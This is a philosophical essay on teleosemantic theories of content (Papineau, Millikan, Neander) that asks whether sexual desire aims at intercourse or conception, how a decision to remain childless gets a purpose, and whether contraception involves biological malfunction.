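In the 1998 answer, Neander accepted that all the links in the antelope's chain are functions of the trait, but asked which failures would show that the trait itself had malfunctioned. An antelope with bad lungs may take up no extra oxygen even though its haemoglobin is as it should be. The trait must have malfunctioned only if the haemoglobin keeps its old structure. Altering the haemoglobin is therefore the trait's specific function, the most immediate effect that is its own contribution.

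Papineau applies this to the desire for food. A hungry man moves his arm, the spoon enters his mouth, food reaches his stomach, he digests it, he stays healthy, he survives and he reproduces. The first two steps depend on his beliefs as well as his desire. If he had thought the food was in a cupboard across the room, the same desire would have made him walk there instead. The steps after the food reaches his stomach depend on other parts of his body. If he fails to digest his meal, the fault is in his gut, not his desire. That leaves getting food into the stomach as the desire's specific function, and therefore its satisfaction condition.

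For sexual desire, the same procedure seems to pick out intercourse. The steps people take towards it vary with their beliefs. For example, one person sends a message and another turns down the lamp. Conception also depends on eggs, sperm and open fallopian tubes, so a woman's sexual desire may work well for years without producing a child if her tubes are blocked.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the claim that specific functions fully solve the problem as controversial, citing Schulte (2019). In *Naturalizing the content of desire*, Schulte calls the standard teleological approach "deeply problematic" and offers a different account of basic desires. The standard approach identifies what a desire is for with a specific kind of effect that the desire has the function of producing.

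The reasoning that excluded conception as the specific function of sexual desire could cause trouble, because it also excludes intercourse. Intercourse also depends on other things, such as a willing partner and a working body. A man paralysed in an accident may feel as much desire as before and never have intercourse again, though nothing is wrong with his desire. Likewise, a broken arm can keep a hungry man from getting food into his stomach. If we follow this reasoning all the way, the specific function of a desire is only something inside the head, such as prompting a decision.

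Papineau could reply by appealing to his view that a desire produces its specific result when the accompanying beliefs are true. A man who tries to lift a spoon with a broken arm has acted on the false belief that he can lift it, but a man who cannot digest his lunch need not have acted on any belief about digestion. So the specific result is the last result that the beliefs guiding the action are about. This seems right, but it means that we cannot find a desire's specific function by looking only for faulty parts. We also have to know which beliefs the action depends on, which we can find out by seeing whether the person would still act if those beliefs changed. The 1998 answer therefore relies on much the same evidence as the 1993 one.

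Another response is to accept that there may be no single right answer. Bergman argues in *Should the teleosemanticist be afraid of semantic indeterminacy?* that some representations may be indeterminate, and that this would be no more disastrous than vagueness. Perhaps there is no fact about whether sexual desire is for intercourse, for climax or for closeness. That would matter little here, since contraception need not prevent any of them. But if the indeterminacy extended to conception, there would be no fact about whether a couple using contraception were getting what they wanted. *Beyond Black Dots and Nutritious Things* counts indeterminacy against a theory when the theory allows several contents but science and common sense support only one. Sex and conception look like such a case, since people often want one without the other.

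### True beliefs and the pill

Papineau's account of belief relies on a principle that gives a further way to test what sexual desire is for. Papineau holds that actions based on true beliefs will satisfy the desires they are aimed at. For a person who wants some result *G*, the pattern is:

1. She wants *G*.
2. She believes that a certain action will produce *G*.
3. Her belief is true.
4. So, when she acts on it, she gets *G*.

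We can apply this to the childless couple. The woman believes that the pill prevents conception, that she has taken it correctly and that her partner is willing. Suppose these beliefs are true. They have sex, and she does not conceive.

Beliefs are supposed to help people get what they want. If the sexual desire of a woman on the pill is for sex, her true beliefs about the pill help her satisfy it. But if her desire is for conception, those beliefs lead her to frustrate it, and she would be more likely to satisfy it if she were wrong about what the pill does.

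A woman who is trying for a baby might take contraceptive pills because she thinks they are vitamins. She wouldn't get what she wants either, but that would be because of a false belief. If she read the label, she would throw the pills away, as we would expect of somebody who really wanted to conceive.

A conflict between two desires would not explain why the first woman has sex while on the pill. If her sexual desire were to conceive, and her considered desire not to conceive overrode it, that would explain why she takes the pill. But once she knew she could not conceive, her sexual desire would give her no reason to have sex. Similarly, a dieter who wants cake may give in or resist, but will not eat a plaster model of one.

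### Does the test beg the question?

Someone who thinks sexual desire is for conception might object that the test assumes what it is meant to prove.

One argument starts from Papineau's own point that the principle cannot determine the contents of beliefs and desires by itself, because it is like one equation with two unknowns. The principle can remain true if we reinterpret both together. Perhaps the woman desires to conceive, and what we took to be her true belief that she is about to have sex is really a false belief that she is about to conceive. She then fails to get what she desires because her belief is false, which the principle allows.

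But beliefs are made up of concepts, and Papineau holds that a concept makes the same systematic contribution to every belief that contains it. The woman uses her concept of conception when she reads the leaflet in the packet and when she advises a sister who is trying for a baby. If the concept means the same thing throughout, the reinterpretation implies that she believes both that she will conceive tonight and that she won't. Changing its meaning to avoid this contradiction would make her advice to her sister nonsensical.

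It would be circular for Papineau to define a desire's purpose as whatever true beliefs help to bring about, because he explains true belief in terms of satisfied desires, and satisfied desires in terms of biological purposes. But we can still use the test to check a proposed content without treating it as a definition, just as we might reject a proposed translation because it made sensible people say foolish things.

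The check assumes that the function of beliefs is to satisfy desires, and Papineau admits that they sometimes have another. He imagines Cuthbert Coward, who would much rather stay unhurt than win a battle. Selection may have disposed people like Cuthbert to believe that they won't be injured, even when they probably will, because those who fight gain the spoils. The false belief serves his biological needs by frustrating his desire to stay unhurt. But the example makes sense only if that desire is not really a desire for descendants. If it were, the false belief would help him satisfy it.

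A defender of the conception reading could reply that desires evolved in a world without the pill, so we should expect them to fail in new surroundings. New surroundings can cause failures, as in Papineau's example of people misjudging sizes under water. In that example, however, the new surroundings cause false beliefs, and the woman on the pill has none.

The defender might then reply that even true beliefs guarantee success only under suitable conditions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that our actions also depend on conditions such as gravity and the concentration of oxygen, about which we may have no beliefs. Perhaps fertility is one of these conditions, and the pill removes it. This would be a fair reply about an ancestor who had sex without ever having thought about fertility, but it is much less convincing about a woman who knows she can't conceive at present and has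 chosen this.

The test assumes that people's beliefs normally guide them towards what they want, but not that sexual desire is for sex. Someone can consistently reject the test if they think that history alone determines a desire's content, even when this means that beliefs don't normally guide people towards what they want. The test also does not apply directly to ancestors who lived before contraception. But the couple inherited the same type of desire that those ancestors had, and on Papineau's theory it is the type that selection gave a purpose.

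### The kimu

Some defenders of teleosemantics are willing to put a creature's history ahead of its apparent preferences when deciding what it wants. The clearest example is their response to a 1992 story by the philosopher Paul Pietroski, retold in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy.

The kimu are imaginary creatures who were once colour-blind. A mutation then gave some of them a mechanism that produces a certain brain state in response to red. These kimu enjoy the state, so every morning they climb the nearest hill to see the rising sun or some red flowers. Predators called snorf hunt in the valley at dawn, and the mutation spreads only because the kimu on the hill escape them.

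Pietroski thinks it obvious that the kimu see red and want to see it. They may never have met a snorf, and might not recognise one if they did. But by the reasoning that led Millikan to read the frog's signal as "food there", the kimu's state means something like "no snorf there", because the absence of snorf was what benefited their ancestors. On that reading, nothing in a kimu's mind represents red. As a test, Pietroski suggests planting a red flag in a crowd of snorf. The kimu would eagerly join them.

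Millikan accepts the result. She holds that a state can represent properties other than the ones that cause it. Otherwise, she argues, a tortoise could hardly have a thought about where food is, because nutritiousness is invisible and cannot directly cause the tortoise to see anything. Carolyn Price also accepts the result, because she thinks it explains the kimu's behaviour better. In her view, we ascribe beliefs and desires to show that behaviour is reasonable, and avoiding snorf is a better reason for climbing a hill than seeing something red. The encyclopedia includes two possible replies to Price. Wanting to see red may be reason enough, and scientists who study minds may ascribe contents for purposes other than showing that behaviour is reasonable.

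The flag does not refute Millikan, since she can say that the kimu have mistaken a dangerous place for a safe one. Contraception makes it harder to treat sexual desire in the same way. Like the flag, it separates two results that used to go together, but the couple have not mistaken sex on the pill for a way of having children. The kimu would be comparable only if they knew all about snorf, knew that the snorf had moved to the hilltop, and still wanted to go up and look at the flowers. Price's standard also supports the ordinary view of the couple, because wanting a child is a very poor reason for having sex on the pill.

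The kimu are a harder case for Papineau than the couple. Intercourse is a step towards having children, so he can choose it as the specific function of sexual desire. But seeing red is not a step in escaping the snorf, since a kimu on the hilltop would be just as safe with its eyes shut. His 1993 test suggests that the kimu want to see red, since they would pursue it whatever else they thought it led to, but his 1998 method seems to give him no way to identify seeing red as the desire's specific function. He might appeal to learning. If the pleasure of seeing red one morning makes a kimu more likely to climb the next, seeing red helps to sustain the desire. Whether this works depends on details that the story leaves out. Some of what people enjoy in sex may raise the same difficulty, if it contributes nothing to conception.

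### From perception to desire

Neander later developed a theory on which the kimu do see red. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the theory holds that a perceptual state represents whatever the perceptual system has the function of responding to when it produces that state. A system responds to something when that thing causes it to do something else. Selection can favour only sensitivities that a system has. The kimu's mechanism responds to red and not to snorf, so its state represents red, even though red was useful to the kimu only because of where it led them.

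The theory must also explain why the state represents a red flower and not the light that the flower reflects, which is a nearer cause. Neander argues that the system responds to the flower *by* responding to the light, and not the other way round. Selection favoured responding to the light as a means of responding to the flower.

This is a plausible account of what the kimu see, but Neander offers it only for sensory and perceptual states, and it does not extend easily to desires. The thing we want usually does not cause our desire for it. Hunger comes from a lack of food, so if a desire represented its normal cause, hunger would be about an empty stomach rather than food. When a couple longs for their first child, that child cannot have caused the longing, because the child does not exist yet.

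The causal theory could still help indirectly. If it explains how the kimu can represent red, then a desire to see red can make use of that ability. But the kimu can also see green leaves and brown earth, and the theory does not explain why they climb a hill to see red rather than those colours. Similarly, it might explain how the couple recognise each other across a room without settling whether they want sex or a child. We have to look at what the desire brings about to settle that, which returns us to Papineau's problem of where to stop in the chain of effects.

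## Where does a considered decision not to have children get its purpose?

Sexual desire has had many effects, and the difficulty was to choose among them, but a new desire has no past effects to choose from. For example, nobody could have wanted tickets for a band's farewell concert before the band existed. Other desires are old but can't have spread because of what they achieved. Berent Enç and Barry Loewer have objected to theories like Papineau's on these grounds, citing the wish to die and the wish to change the past. Dying doesn't generally help people leave descendants, and nobody has ever changed the past. Kingsbury, in *A Proper Understanding of Millikan*, adds the more ordinary example of wanting it to stop raining. If a desire's aim is the effect that made past desires of its type spread, these desires seem to have no aim, yet we know what would satisfy them.

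The wish never to have children raises the same problem, because a person who fulfils it leaves no child to inherit it. Selection could favour a wish to space births, or even childlessness in someone who helped her siblings enough. But suppose a woman decides against children because she likes her work and her quiet evenings, and has no plans to help raise her sister's family instead. It is hard to believe that her wish exists because earlier wishes like it kept people childless. She still wants to remain childless, and a pregnancy would frustrate that wish.

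### Functions for things that never existed before

Millikan's solution is that a new item can take its function from the mechanism that produced it. *Explanation in Biopsychology* compares such mechanisms to a copying machine, whose general function is to produce a match for whatever someone puts into it. If a child puts in a drawing of a giraffe that she finished this morning, the machine now has the function of producing a copy of that drawing, although no copying machine has had that function before.

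She finds the same thing in ducklings. A duckling has a mechanism for memorising what its mother looks like, and the resulting memory has the function of helping the duckling recognise that particular duck. If the duckling is its mother's first, perhaps nothing in history has had that function before.

A chameleon's skin pattern is an example of what the new item inherits. The skin changes to match the surface the chameleon is sitting on, so that predators overlook the animal. On a log with an unusual pattern of moss, the skin may take on a pattern that no chameleon has ever had. Kingsbury explains that this pattern inherits the functions its mechanism has beyond producing it, so the pattern has the function of hiding the chameleon.

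For desires, the reasoning goes as follows:

1. Selection favoured mechanisms that form desires to suit people's circumstances, because acting on those desires often helped our ancestors.
2. These mechanisms have the function of producing desires that lead people to bring about what the desires represent.
3. In somebody's particular circumstances, they produce a desire that perhaps nobody has had before.
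4. The new desire takes over the part of the mechanisms' function that goes beyond producing it, and so it has the function of bringing about what it represents.

So the woman's decision has the function of keeping her childless, even if she is the first person ever to make it.

The fourth step seems to give the decision too many functions. The mechanisms that form desires had the further function of helping people reproduce. The decision should then inherit that function too, so its functions would be to prevent children and, more distantly, to produce descendants. Millikan can accept this, since she thinks most traits have a series of functions. But she needs a reason to say that the decision is *about* only preventing children.

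Kingsbury's reason concerns the systems that use the desire. Her example is a craving for something sweet, which in the past gave people energy by leading them to eat sugar. The digestive system benefits from the craving, but the systems that use it as a guide are those that draw inferences and cause behaviour. They combine the craving with a belief that there is chocolate in the desk drawer, and the person opens the drawer. Sugar-free sweets would satisfy the craving but do little for the person's blood sugar. In the same way, these systems combine the woman's decision with her beliefs about pills and chemists' opening hours, and she can carry it out without considering how many descendants she will have.

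A more serious difficulty is that the mechanisms may have formed the wrong desire. If their function is to form desires that suit a person's circumstances, and "suit" means helping her reproduce, then perhaps they should have made a healthy woman of thirty long for a baby. Her decision not to have children would then be the result of a malfunction, and it is not obvious what purpose such a result has.

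Millikan's comparison between desires and blueprints helps more here. Builders are supposed to build the house in the blueprint, even if the design is foolish. Likewise, the systems that carry out a desire have the function of producing what it represents, whether or not it was a good desire to form. Millikan lists "the acquisition of harmful desires" among the ways cognition can fail, separately from the failure to realise healthy desires, so a harmful desire is still a desire for something. The woman's decision can therefore have the function of keeping her childless even if it does nothing for her genes.

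### How can a new desire represent anything?

The fourth step assumes that the new desire already represents something. Millikan explains this by a rule that matches representations to states of affairs. Her example is the dance by which a honey bee directs other bees to nectar. If the dance turns by a few degrees, the direction it represents shifts correspondingly. This rule explains why dances led bees to nectar in the past, and it also covers directions in which no bee has ever danced. Human desires are supposed to work similarly, so that replacing the concept of a dog with the concept of a child turns a desire for a dog into a desire for a child. According to Kingsbury, the rule also covers desires that have never helped to bring about their own satisfaction, such as the wish for the rain to stop.

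The philosopher Jerry Fodor suspected that Millikan had "sneaked a look" at what people want before announcing what their desires are for. Kingsbury replies that history determines a desire's function, and that we use our knowledge of what people want only to find out what that function is. We also have to guess at the functions of other traits from what they do now. This answers the charge of circularity, but the theory is still incomplete. The rule for bees is easy to state, but for human desires we have a good argument that there must be a rule and only a rough idea of what it is.

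The bee dance also lacks negation, which the woman's decision requires. Millikan (2021) points out in *Varieties of Purposive Behavior* that a bee cannot use the dance to say that there is no nectar behind the barn. An animal with equally limited inner representations might avoid mating, but it could not want to remain childless, because it could not represent the absence of children.

Papineau replies to Enç and Loewer that new desires are built from concepts whose contents are already fixed. The woman needed the concept of having a child, which she and other people use when they count a neighbour's children or plan for their own, and some way of representing "not" and "ever". Together, these concepts determine what would satisfy her wish, just as familiar words determine the meaning of a new sentence, so she did not need a history of successful wishes for childlessness.

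Papineau's account seems to handle the wish to change the past better than Millikan's. Suppose a mother of three sometimes wishes that she had never had children. Her wish is clear, though nothing she does can fulfil it. On Millikan's account, the wish apparently has the function of bringing about something impossible. Millikan allows for functions that are rarely performed, but this one never could be. Papineau can say that the wish has content because its concepts do, without giving the wish a function of its own.

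His answer limits how far his original explanation applies, however. He began by explaining what desires are about through what they are for, and then explained beliefs in terms of desires. If many desires get their contents from concepts, and beliefs help to fix those concepts, then only a basic stock of desires get their contents from what they are for. That may be acceptable, as long as the basic stock is large enough to fix the rest. In practice his view is close to Millikan's, because her rule also depends on how concepts combine.

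Millikan's view that a general design can cover new cases is easier to accept for the digestive system than for the mind. In *Reading Mother Nature's Mind*, Millikan (2021) says that her digestive system was designed to digest French fries and chocolate mousse, though selection did not favour digesting those foods specifically. But she thinks it matters whether something follows logically from a design or is merely caused by it. Her example, taken from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, is a chess computer that constantly brings its queen out early, although its program has no instruction to do so. In her view, the computer was designed to behave that way if the tendency follows logically from the program.

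If people have a general ability to compare possible futures and want the one they judge best, then someone who wants a childless future because they judge it best is using that ability as designed, just as a gut is working as designed when it digests the starch in a French fry. A wish that was only a side effect of a drug would be different, because the drug would have caused it without involving that ability.

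### Selection within a lifetime or a culture

Perhaps the woman's decision doesn't need to borrow a purpose from mechanisms that evolved long ago, since other selection processes may also confer functions.

Like Papineau, Dretske counts learning as one of these processes, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Millikan gives the example of someone who smiles at you every time you blink, until you blink more often. Your blinking then has a new biological purpose, to produce smiles, even if you never realise this.

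Some contraceptive habits could acquire a purpose through reward. A woman who was very relieved when a pregnancy scare passed may become much more careful about taking her pill. Her carefulness then has the purpose of preventing pregnancy, because avoiding pregnancy rewarded her. But a seventeen-year-old girl who has never had sex may decide never to have children. Nothing has yet rewarded her for being childless in a way that could explain her decision, since all her friends are childless too. As Millikan says, this sort of learning also does not by itself produce any thought of the goal.

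Justin Garson appeals to selection among parts of the brain. A growing brain forms many more connections between nerve cells than it keeps. Connections do not have offspring, so on a strict definition they do not undergo selection. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Garson argues for a looser definition that only requires some things to be retained and others not.

This would allow a circuit to acquire a function within one person's life, without any copying. But it could also give functions to far too many things. Hard pebbles last longer on a beach than soft ones, but nobody thinks their hardness is *for* anything, so the definition needs some restriction. Even with one, it probably would not explain the purpose of a decision that somebody reached in an afternoon. It might explain what the circuits she reasons with are for, but she would have used the same circuits if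 she had decided to have children.

Millikan also counts the spread of customs. In *On the Rumored Takeover by the Genes and the Memes*, she uses Richard Dawkins's word "memes" for "things that spread because people copy them". Her examples include tunes, proverbs, fashions and techniques. A custom of having no children can last for centuries because customs do not need descendants to spread. Monks, for example, pass on a vow of celibacy to novices who are not their sons.

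Of these processes, this one most easily produces something whose function is to prevent births. People take up contraception because others have found that it works, so the function of the practice is to prevent conception, which it does very well.

A custom's purpose may differ from the purpose of someone who follows it, though. A fashion for small families might spread because it makes people look respectable, while one couple follows it because they can only afford one child. According to Raiskums's (2005) review, Millikan's *Varieties of Meaning* (2004) treats social coordination as a purpose that keeps memes in circulation. But people who follow a custom may never have thought about coordination.

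A set of lecture notes, *Some Thoughts on Millikan's Varieties of Meaning*, raises a further problem about customs such as astrology, which may not serve the people who adopt them. Astrology's only purpose seems to be getting copied, but every surviving meme gets copied, so by that standard they would all have the same purpose. The same problem arose when every desire seemed to be for spreading genes. The notes suggest looking at the human mechanisms that support copying, such as a tendency to conform that helps people cooperate. That might distinguish useful customs from those that exploit us, but it would not explain why a particular woman decided against children.

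Learning and custom can therefore explain the purposes of many things her decision relies on, including her concepts, her habits and the pill. But Millikan's derived functions or Papineau's combination of concepts better explain the purpose of the decision itself.

### When purposes conflict

A man putting in a contact lens for the first time tries not to blink but blinks anyway. The reflex has the function of keeping things out of his eye, which conflicts with his aim of putting the lens in. Like the beaver's slap, the reflex keeps its function even if, as Millikan (1995) observes, it usually goes off uselessly.

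*Varieties of Meaning*, which opens with a similar case of somebody trying not to blink, argues that the reflex has a real purpose, as the man does. Most people would say that we speak of the reflex's purpose only by analogy. In a review of the book, Trakakis says that Millikan puts the two purposes on an equal footing, because all purposes originate in "adaptation by some form of selection". Raiskums reports that she calls the intention a purpose of the whole person and the reflex's purpose "subpersonal", but sees no theoretically interesting line between them. The purposes of customs can conflict with either kind.

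On this account, a woman on the pill has at least three sets of purposes. Her ovaries have the function of releasing eggs that can become children, the practice of taking the pill has the function of preventing this, and her decision has the function of keeping her childless. Here the custom and the decision serve the same end, but in a town where families expect women to have children, custom may instead promote reproduction, as the ovaries do.

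Sexual desire is less involved in the conflict than one might expect. If it is for intercourse, as Papineau's arguments suggest, then the pill prevents only its more distant functions. The eye-blink is a clearer case of conflict, because the man's intention and his reflex's function require opposite things of the same eyelid, so at most one can be fulfilled.

Sometimes a biological purpose works through a person's decision, as it did with Cuthbert Coward. Kingsbury discusses the claim that women remember labour as less painful than it was, perhaps because selection favoured mothers willing to become pregnant again. If such a memory persuades a mother to have a second child, the decision is still hers, in the sense that her own desires and beliefs produce it.

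On Millikan's account, the decision's purpose is the only one of the three that belongs to the woman as a whole person. Millikan distinguishes biological purposes from intentional ones, which an animal pursues by making and using representations of its surroundings or its goals. The woman represents a future without children, chooses means to it, and can take a test to find out whether they have worked. Her ovaries do none of this, and neither does natural selection. Millikan remarks that nobody supposes Nature's purposes are represented anywhere, except by some of the creatures it has produced. So the woman's decision does not go against anyone's plan for her. But Millikan does not say that her purpose is more real than the function of her ovaries.

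### Do intentions have a different kind of purpose?

In *Purposes, Parts, and Persons* (2020), the philosopher Subrena Smith disputes Millikan's claim that no interesting line divides biological purposes from intentional ones. Smith relies on biologists' distinction between proximate explanations, which describe how something works now, and ultimate explanations, which say why it evolved. A proximate explanation of birdsong might mention hormones and lengthening days, while an ultimate one might mention that singing helped the birds' ancestors attract mates.

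Smith grants that intentions and the neural mechanisms behind them plausibly both have proper functions, but it doesn't follow that an intention is purposeful only because it has one. On Smith's view, a person's intentions are purposeful in the proximate sense, while the neural mechanisms are purposeful in the ultimate sense. So the purposes of intentions don't reduce to those of the mechanisms, even if we accept derived functions.

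Contraception makes this objection attractive. If we ask why a woman took a contraceptive pill this morning, "because she doesn't want to get pregnant" seems to be a complete answer of its kind, without any reference to her ancestors. And to predict what she will do when the chemist runs out of her usual brand, knowing her intention is much more useful than knowing why brains evolved.

Millikan could accept all of this. On her account, the derived function of the woman's decision is to keep her childless, which is also what she is trying to do according to the proximate explanation. The decision has that function because selection favoured a mechanism for forming desires, but the function differs from the reason the mechanism evolved. *Millikan's Teleosemantics and Communicative Agency* treats proximate and ultimate explanations as complementary, and as constraining each other little, if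 at all. If this is right, Millikan's ultimate explanation of why people have intentions need not compete with the proximate explanation of what the woman did.

She can also ask what makes something a success or a failure. Millikan's example is the circuit diagram that comes with a clothes dryer. The diagram describes how the dryer was meant to work, not how it actually works, which is why you look at it when the dryer has broken down. A complete description of the processes in the woman's brain would cover both the mornings when she takes her pill and the mornings when she forgets, but we couldn't tell from that description alone that forgetting was a failure.

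Smith might answer that the intention supplies the standard, because it represents her remaining childless and a pregnancy would not match it. But this answer requires an account of how the intention comes to represent anything, and Millikan's account appeals to functions. The objection is therefore much stronger for someone who already has another theory of content. On such a theory, an accidental double of a living person could, from its first moment, intend to remain childless, though none of its parts would have a function on Millikan's definition.

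Smith is still partly right to demand a line between the woman's decision and the workings of her ovaries. If the woman learned that her pills were made of chalk, she would buy others, but no information would change what her ovaries were doing. Millikan herself distinguishes purposes that work through representations from those that do not, so her claim is best understood as about where purposes come from rather than how they work.

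González de Prado Salas, in *Whose purposes?*, raises the related objection that the purposes evolution provides belong to lineages rather than to individual traits or organisms. This would make it hard to explain how a decision with no lineage gets a purpose. Millikan can reply with the example of a duckling's memory of its mother. The mechanism that formed the memory belongs to a long line of such mechanisms, but the memory is for recognising one particular duck. If this is her first duckling, no earlier duckling's memory had that purpose.

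## Is anything malfunctioning when contraception prevents a birth?

The function of ovaries is to release eggs, but when a woman takes the contraceptive pill for thirty years, hers release few or none in that time. Whether this is a malfunction depends on why the ovaries aren't performing their function. A swimmer's lungs, for example, take in no air while she holds her breath, but nothing is wrong with them.

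### Four reasons why a function goes unperformed

The trait itself may be faulty. The db/db mouse, a laboratory strain, becomes obese because it has defective receptors for leptin, a hormone that helps control hunger.

A trait can fail to perform its function because conditions are unsuitable, even when the trait itself is not defective. Millikan uses "Normal", with a capital N, for the conditions that explain how a trait performed its function while selection was favouring it. Normal conditions need not be common. For example, a male glow-worm finds a female by her light, and the Normal condition for his search is darkness. Near street lamps he may never find one, although nothing is wrong with his eyes.

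Another working system may hold the trait back, as the swimmer's self-control holds back her breathing. This also happens without any decision. For example, frequent breastfeeding tends to suppress a mother's ovulation, which helps to space her children.

A trait may also do its own job without producing the usual benefit. A heart can pump well while a clot keeps blood from reaching the leg. The heart has performed its specific function, and only a more distant function has failed.

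A trait malfunctions only when the trait itself is faulty. The other reasons a trait may not perform its function can overlap, because people often stop their organs from performing their functions by changing the conditions around them. To find out whether a trait is faulty, we can ask whether it would perform its function if we removed the obstacle and restored the old conditions. The swimmer's lungs are not faulty, since she breathes as soon as she surfaces, but the mouse's receptors are, because they would not work under any conditions.

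The cause of a trait's condition doesn't matter under this test. Cofnas (2016), in *A teleofunctional account of evolutionary mismatch*, discusses thalidomide, a drug that can stop a baby's hands from developing well enough to grasp. The drug comes from the baby's surroundings, but the hands are faulty because they would not grasp in any surroundings. Cofnas contrasts this with the pale, spotted moths that once hid on lichen-covered trees in England. When factory smoke killed the lichen, the moths became easy to see, though their wings had not changed.

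Cofnas calls both cases mismatch, by which he means any change in the environment that stops traits from producing the effects for which selection favoured them. The word is more useful here if it covers only cases like the moths, in which a sound trait no longer brings its old benefit because the environment has changed. In *The Idea of Mismatch in Evolutionary Medicine*, Bourrat and Griffiths defend the variety of uses, arguing that researchers have a rigorous theory that distinguishes several forms of mismatch.

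The mouse and the glow-worm come from *Biological Criteria of Disease* (Matthewson and Griffiths, 2017), which has its own list of four ways in which something can go wrong for an organism. Veit (2021), in *Biological normativity*, explains that two of these are faulty mechanisms and abnormal environments, while the other two concern fitness. A monkey flower on poor ground flowers early and produces few seeds. Selection shaped it to do this on poor ground, which its ancestors also met, but it still does worse than flowers elsewhere. A water flea whose mother detected many predators grows defensive spikes. The spikes are likely to help, but they are wasted if few predators turn up.

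Matthewson and Griffiths hold that a condition can be pathological only if a trait fails to produce its selected effect or the organism's fitness falls. Lifelong contraception may well meet this requirement, since it leaves a person with no children of their own. Meeting it is not sufficient for disease, so the couple need not be ill. But the requirement covers more than malfunction, since a fall in fitness is enough to meet it.

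The philosopher Peter Schwartz objects that an organism has a disease only if something is wrong *with* it, not merely if something goes wrong *for* it. Veit defends the broader list because biologists make all four kinds of judgement in their work, which he thinks makes the judgements scientific. He may be right about biology, but Schwartz's distinction is the one that matters for malfunction. Nothing is wrong with the monkey flower. The childless couple have what they wanted, so it is doubtful that anything has even gone wrong for them, though having no children hinders the spread of their genes.

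### Six cases

A person can be childless when every part of them is working properly or when one part is faulty, so each part has to be assessed separately. In the table, "planning faculty" means whatever forms a person's considered desires and chooses how to satisfy them. The last two rows are about the couple with fallopian tubes scarred shut by an infection, first while they are trying for a baby and then when they adopt one.

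| Case | Reproductive organs | Sexual desire | Planning faculty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Condom | Sound; the condom keeps sperm from the egg | Does its own job; no conception follows | Sound; it holds the organs back |
| Pill | Sound; added hormones suppress ovulation | Does its own job; no conception follows | Sound; it holds the organs back |
| Vasectomy | Faulty tubes, sound testes | Does its own job; no conception follows | Sound; it brought about the fault |
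| Lifelong celibacy | Sound; sperm and egg never meet | Usually sound; the planning faculty holds it back | Sound |
| Infertility from disease | Faulty tubes, sound ovaries | Does its own job; no conception follows | Sound; its plan fails because of the tubes |
| Adoption | Tubes still faulty; adopting makes no difference | Not involved | Sound; it gets the couple a child to bring up |

The condom is the simplest case. The man's testes make sperm and the woman's ovaries release eggs as they normally do, but a layer of latex keeps the sperm from reaching the egg.

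The usual kind of pill looks more like damage because it works inside the body. It contains synthetic versions of two hormones that the ovaries make. In response, the woman's brain does not send the signals that would make an ovary release an egg, much as in pregnancy. When she stops taking the pill, she normally starts ovulating again within a few months. Her ovaries are healthy organs in unusual conditions. One could even argue that they have not failed to perform their function, if that function is to release an egg when the signals arrive.

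In a vasectomy, a surgeon cuts or seals the tubes that carry sperm from the testes. The tubes' function is to carry sperm, and they can no longer do so in any surroundings, so they are malfunctioning. This is true even though the man wanted the operation, just as a kidney that somebody crushed on purpose would still be malfunctioning.

Unlike the swimmer, who can breathe again whenever she likes, the man with the vasectomy needs a second operation to repair his tubes if he changes his mind, and it may not work. He is physically in much the same position as the woman with the scarred tubes, and differs from her in being pleased about it.

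### Desire without its usual results

If sexual desire is for intercourse, it does its own job whenever the couple have sex, with or without contraception.

Cofnas describes something similar in cats. A hunting cat stalks, pounces, kills and eats, and each of these has its own trigger and its own drive. In the wild, one usually leads to the next. In a flat, the cat does them separately, stalking shadows, pouncing on string and eating from a dish, but none of its drives need be faulty. Cofnas notes that reproduction in many animals is a similar chain, in which courtship leads to mating, and mating to young that trigger parental care. Contraception allows mating without parental care, and adoption the reverse.

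So the couple's sexual desire is a case of mismatch, though one that people have arranged for themselves. Calling it a mismatch is not a criticism, because a mismatch can be good for the organism. Cofnas points out that mice may have mechanisms for escaping cats that achieve nothing in a place without cats, and that such a place is good for mice. Not every use of contraception is a mismatch on his definition. If a mother takes the pill to space her births and raises more children as a result, her desires still have the effect that selection favoured them for.

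Celibacy may or may not involve a malfunction of sexual desire. A monk who feels desire and keeps his vow has a working desire and a working will that restrains it. Someone else may be celibate because they have never felt sexual desire. That might result from a fault in the mechanism that usually produces desire, or it might be ordinary variation, and we can't tell which from their celibacy alone.

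Adoption involves another trait, the disposition to become attached to a baby in one's care. Reed warblers that feed a cuckoo chick have mistaken it for their own, but adoptive parents know that the child is unrelated. Their attachment need not be a malfunction, because evolved responses to kin often depend on cues and are little affected by knowledge. Cofnas reports that siblings who grow up together normally develop a sexual aversion to each other, that siblings raised apart often do not, and that being told of the relationship seems to make little difference. Parental attachment may work in the same way. If its cue is a small child who needs looking after, it is working properly when adoptive parents love their child.

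### Is the planning faculty at fault?

The table lists the planning faculty as working properly in every case, which is its most questionable classification. A woman's wish to remain childless, however clear its content, might still come from a faulty mechanism that should have made her want a baby.

Some decisions against having children do come from a malfunction. If a woman is sure that any child of hers would be a demon, we can tell that something is wrong with the way she forms beliefs because evidence makes no difference to her. But a woman who decides against children because she likes her work and her quiet evenings is responding to real features of her life, and she might reconsider if they changed.

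However, a narrower fault could leave everything else intact, as colour-blindness does. Perhaps people have a special mechanism for wanting children, and hers is broken. It is an open question whether such a mechanism exists. As long as sexual desire reliably led to babies, and affection for babies kept them alive, there was less selection pressure for a separate wish to have them. A woman who lacks the wish might be missing a part if the mechanism evolved, but not if it never did.

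This could hardly explain why most families are now small, because family sizes fell within a few generations, far too quickly for selection to have broken the mechanism in most people. A condition can be common without being healthy, as Matthewson and Griffiths observe, since a parasite such as lice can infest a whole population for generations. But lice can be found on the people they infest, and nobody has found comparable damage in people who stop at two children.

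People can also learn the wrong lesson through faculties that are working properly. Garson, in *The Developmental Plasticity Challenge to Wakefield's View*, discusses strategies that suit a child's early environment but turn out badly when the adult environment is different. The same could happen to the eldest of nine children in a poor household who spends her girlhood minding babies, concludes that they mean exhaustion, and never wants one, although as an adult she has money and plenty of help. Garson argues that some mental disorders might arise in this way, and he calls them cases of disorder *without* dysfunction because the mechanisms responded as they should to the early environment.

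### Can a whole person malfunction?

Selected-effect theories do not by themselves show that a woman who uses contraception, and whose parts are all sound, is failing to do what human beings are for. Neander's definition assigns functions only to the parts of an organism, and a woman is not a part of some larger organism whose ancestors did well because they contained women like her. The claim that the function of a human being is to reproduce needs a further premise.

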